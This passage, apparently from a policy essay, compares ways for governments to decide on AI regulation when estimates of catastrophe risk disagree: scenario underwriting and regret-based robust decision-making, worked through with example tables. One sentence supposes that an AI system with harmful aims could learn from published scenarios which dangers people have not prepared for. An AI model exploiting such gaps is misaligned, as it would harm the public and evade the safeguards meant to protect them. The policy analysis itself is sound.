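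Carpenter and colleagues have different people write the disaster scenarios and estimate their probabilities, because writers may exaggerate. Someone who has spent weeks making a disaster convincing may come to think it likely, while underwriters who had no part in the story can view it sceptically and give it a very low probability. This helps only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. If they are just as anxious, their estimates could lead a regulator to delay or ban a technology that it would rightly have allowed without the exercise.

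The main objection is that nobody can check the underwriters' probabilities. The Atlanta exercise was mainly about losses, which insurers can work out from the value of the buildings and the number of workers in the area. They have no past claims to help them estimate the chance of the attack, and the dispute over AI risk is largely about chances. The model in *Dark Speculation* allows for errors in the loss estimates but assumes that they average out to zero, which they won't if all the underwriters make the same mistake.

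A detailed attack scenario makes the loss easier to estimate, but added detail also makes the scenario less likely to happen exactly as written. Underwriters would therefore have to price the whole class of similar attacks, and two underwriters might define that class differently.

If nobody prices a scenario they wrote, one effect of felt competence should be weaker. Felt competence could still influence which scenarios writers choose, because they may favour dangers they understand well, as Carpenter and colleagues accept. It could also influence the pricing, if underwriters who know terrorism or cyber crime well trust their instincts about AI. Asking underwriters for a probability and a loss, rather than a premium, at least keeps any extra charge for unknown odds out of the estimate.

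The proposal is a mathematical model and a plan for an institution, and no agency has tried it on AI. Its designers think that running it is the way to find out whether it is useful. They also warn that attackers, or an AI system with harmful aims, could learn from published stories which dangers people have not prepared for. Keeping some stories private would reduce that risk but make those stories harder for outsiders to criticise.

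### Policies that hold across a range of estimates

Officials can also start with the policies and ask how each would turn out under different estimates. Robust decision-making, a method from the research organisation RAND, does this. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its purpose as improving decisions rather than predictions. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures to find those in which it fails.

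A small example shows the idea. Suppose an AI catastrophe would again cost 100 units, and the government's advisers put the chance at either 1% or 10%. The government has three options, with invented figures:

- no new rules, which cost nothing;
- compulsory safety testing, which costs 1 unit and cuts the chance by 40%;
- strict licensing, which costs 4 units and cuts the chance by 80%.

The regret of a policy is how much worse it does than the best option for a given risk.

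| Policy | Expected loss if the risk is 1% | Expected loss if the risk is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Compulsory testing | 1.6 | 7 | 1 |
| Strict licensing | 4.2 | 6 | 3.2 |

Testing isn't the best policy at either figure, but it is never more than 1 unit worse than the best. A government following Savage's rule of minimizing the largest regret would choose testing. A government following the worst-case rule would choose strict licensing, because that rule depends only on the 10% column.

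The advisers did not have to agree on the risk for the government to reach a decision, but somebody had to decide which estimates to admit. The result changes with the range:

| Estimates admitted | Largest regret, no new rules | Largest regret, testing | Largest regret, licensing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.2 | No new rules |
| 1% to 10% | 4 | 1 | 3.2 | Testing |
| 1% to 20% | 12 | 5 | 3.2 | Licensing |

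Hinton's upper figure of 20% would be enough to move the government from testing to licensing. In all three rows, the government would have made the same choice using only the midpoint of the range, so deciding with a range can amount to deciding with a single number.

The main objection is that an estimate counts fully once it is in the range, however weak its support. Suppose an official thinks the 1% figure is nine times as likely to be right as the 10% figure. The weighted average is then 1.9%, and the best policy would be to add no new rules, but the regret rule would still choose testing. Weighting the estimates would solve this, but the advisers can't agree on the weights. The argument that AI risk probabilities lack adequate justification also applies to the ends of a range.

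Real applications rely less on one pair of figures. Lempert (2016) describes a water supply study that tested strategies against 24,000 possible futures and scored them on 26 outcomes. Many of the strategies were adaptive, meaning they started with modest steps and set out what to monitor and how to respond. An adaptive AI policy might begin with testing and move to licensing if the evidence of danger grew.

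Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. They separate measures that are useful whenever very capable AI arrives, such as having government experts who can evaluate AI systems, from measures that make sense only on a particular forecast, such as strict safety rules in the near term. They also suggest signals for reconsidering a plan, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against automatic responses, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and AI has already passed several milestones without any dramatic change in policy. They concede that many of the preparations they describe may come too late if AI matches human abilities within a few years. The measures meant to be useful on any timeline may therefore be less useful if AI advances quickly.

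*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that rules for public bodies should also work across several possible futures. It cites scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in which AI progress by 2030 ranges from a plateau to acceleration. The OECD thinks current evidence can't rule any of them out. If so, a narrow range is hard to justify, and a wide one tends to favour the most costly precaution, as the table shows.

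Researchers have tested parts of this approach, though not on AI risk. Phadnis and colleagues (2015) found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with students. Two examined confidence and reached opposite conclusions, so it is unclear whether thinking through several futures makes people less sure of their own view. In the third, students who used scenarios were less influenced by how a problem was worded and rated their decisions as better. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a plan for managing a fishery, to compare scenarios with forecasts. In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) used experiments and interviews to study scenarios picked out by a computer as cases where a policy fails. The water study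 shows that planners can use the method on a real problem, but comparing its results with those of ordinary planning would take years.

Choosing a policy this way mostly shifts the influence of felt competence to the choice of range. An official who feels sure about AI can leave the 20% estimate out of the range as unreasonable instead of rejecting it openly. People also tend to make their ranges too narrow, as Heath and Tversky's volunteers did when they guessed distances.

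A government could limit this by fixing a rule for which estimates to admit before anyone works out which policy each range favours. That would stop officials from picking the range that supports the policy they already prefer, but the decision would still depend on the rule. If the rule admitted the expert panel's medians for 2100, which were 2% under slow AI progress and 10% under rapid progress, the government in the example would choose testing. If it admitted the middle 90% of answers from the 1,321 AI researchers, which ran from 0% to 70%, the government would choose licensing.
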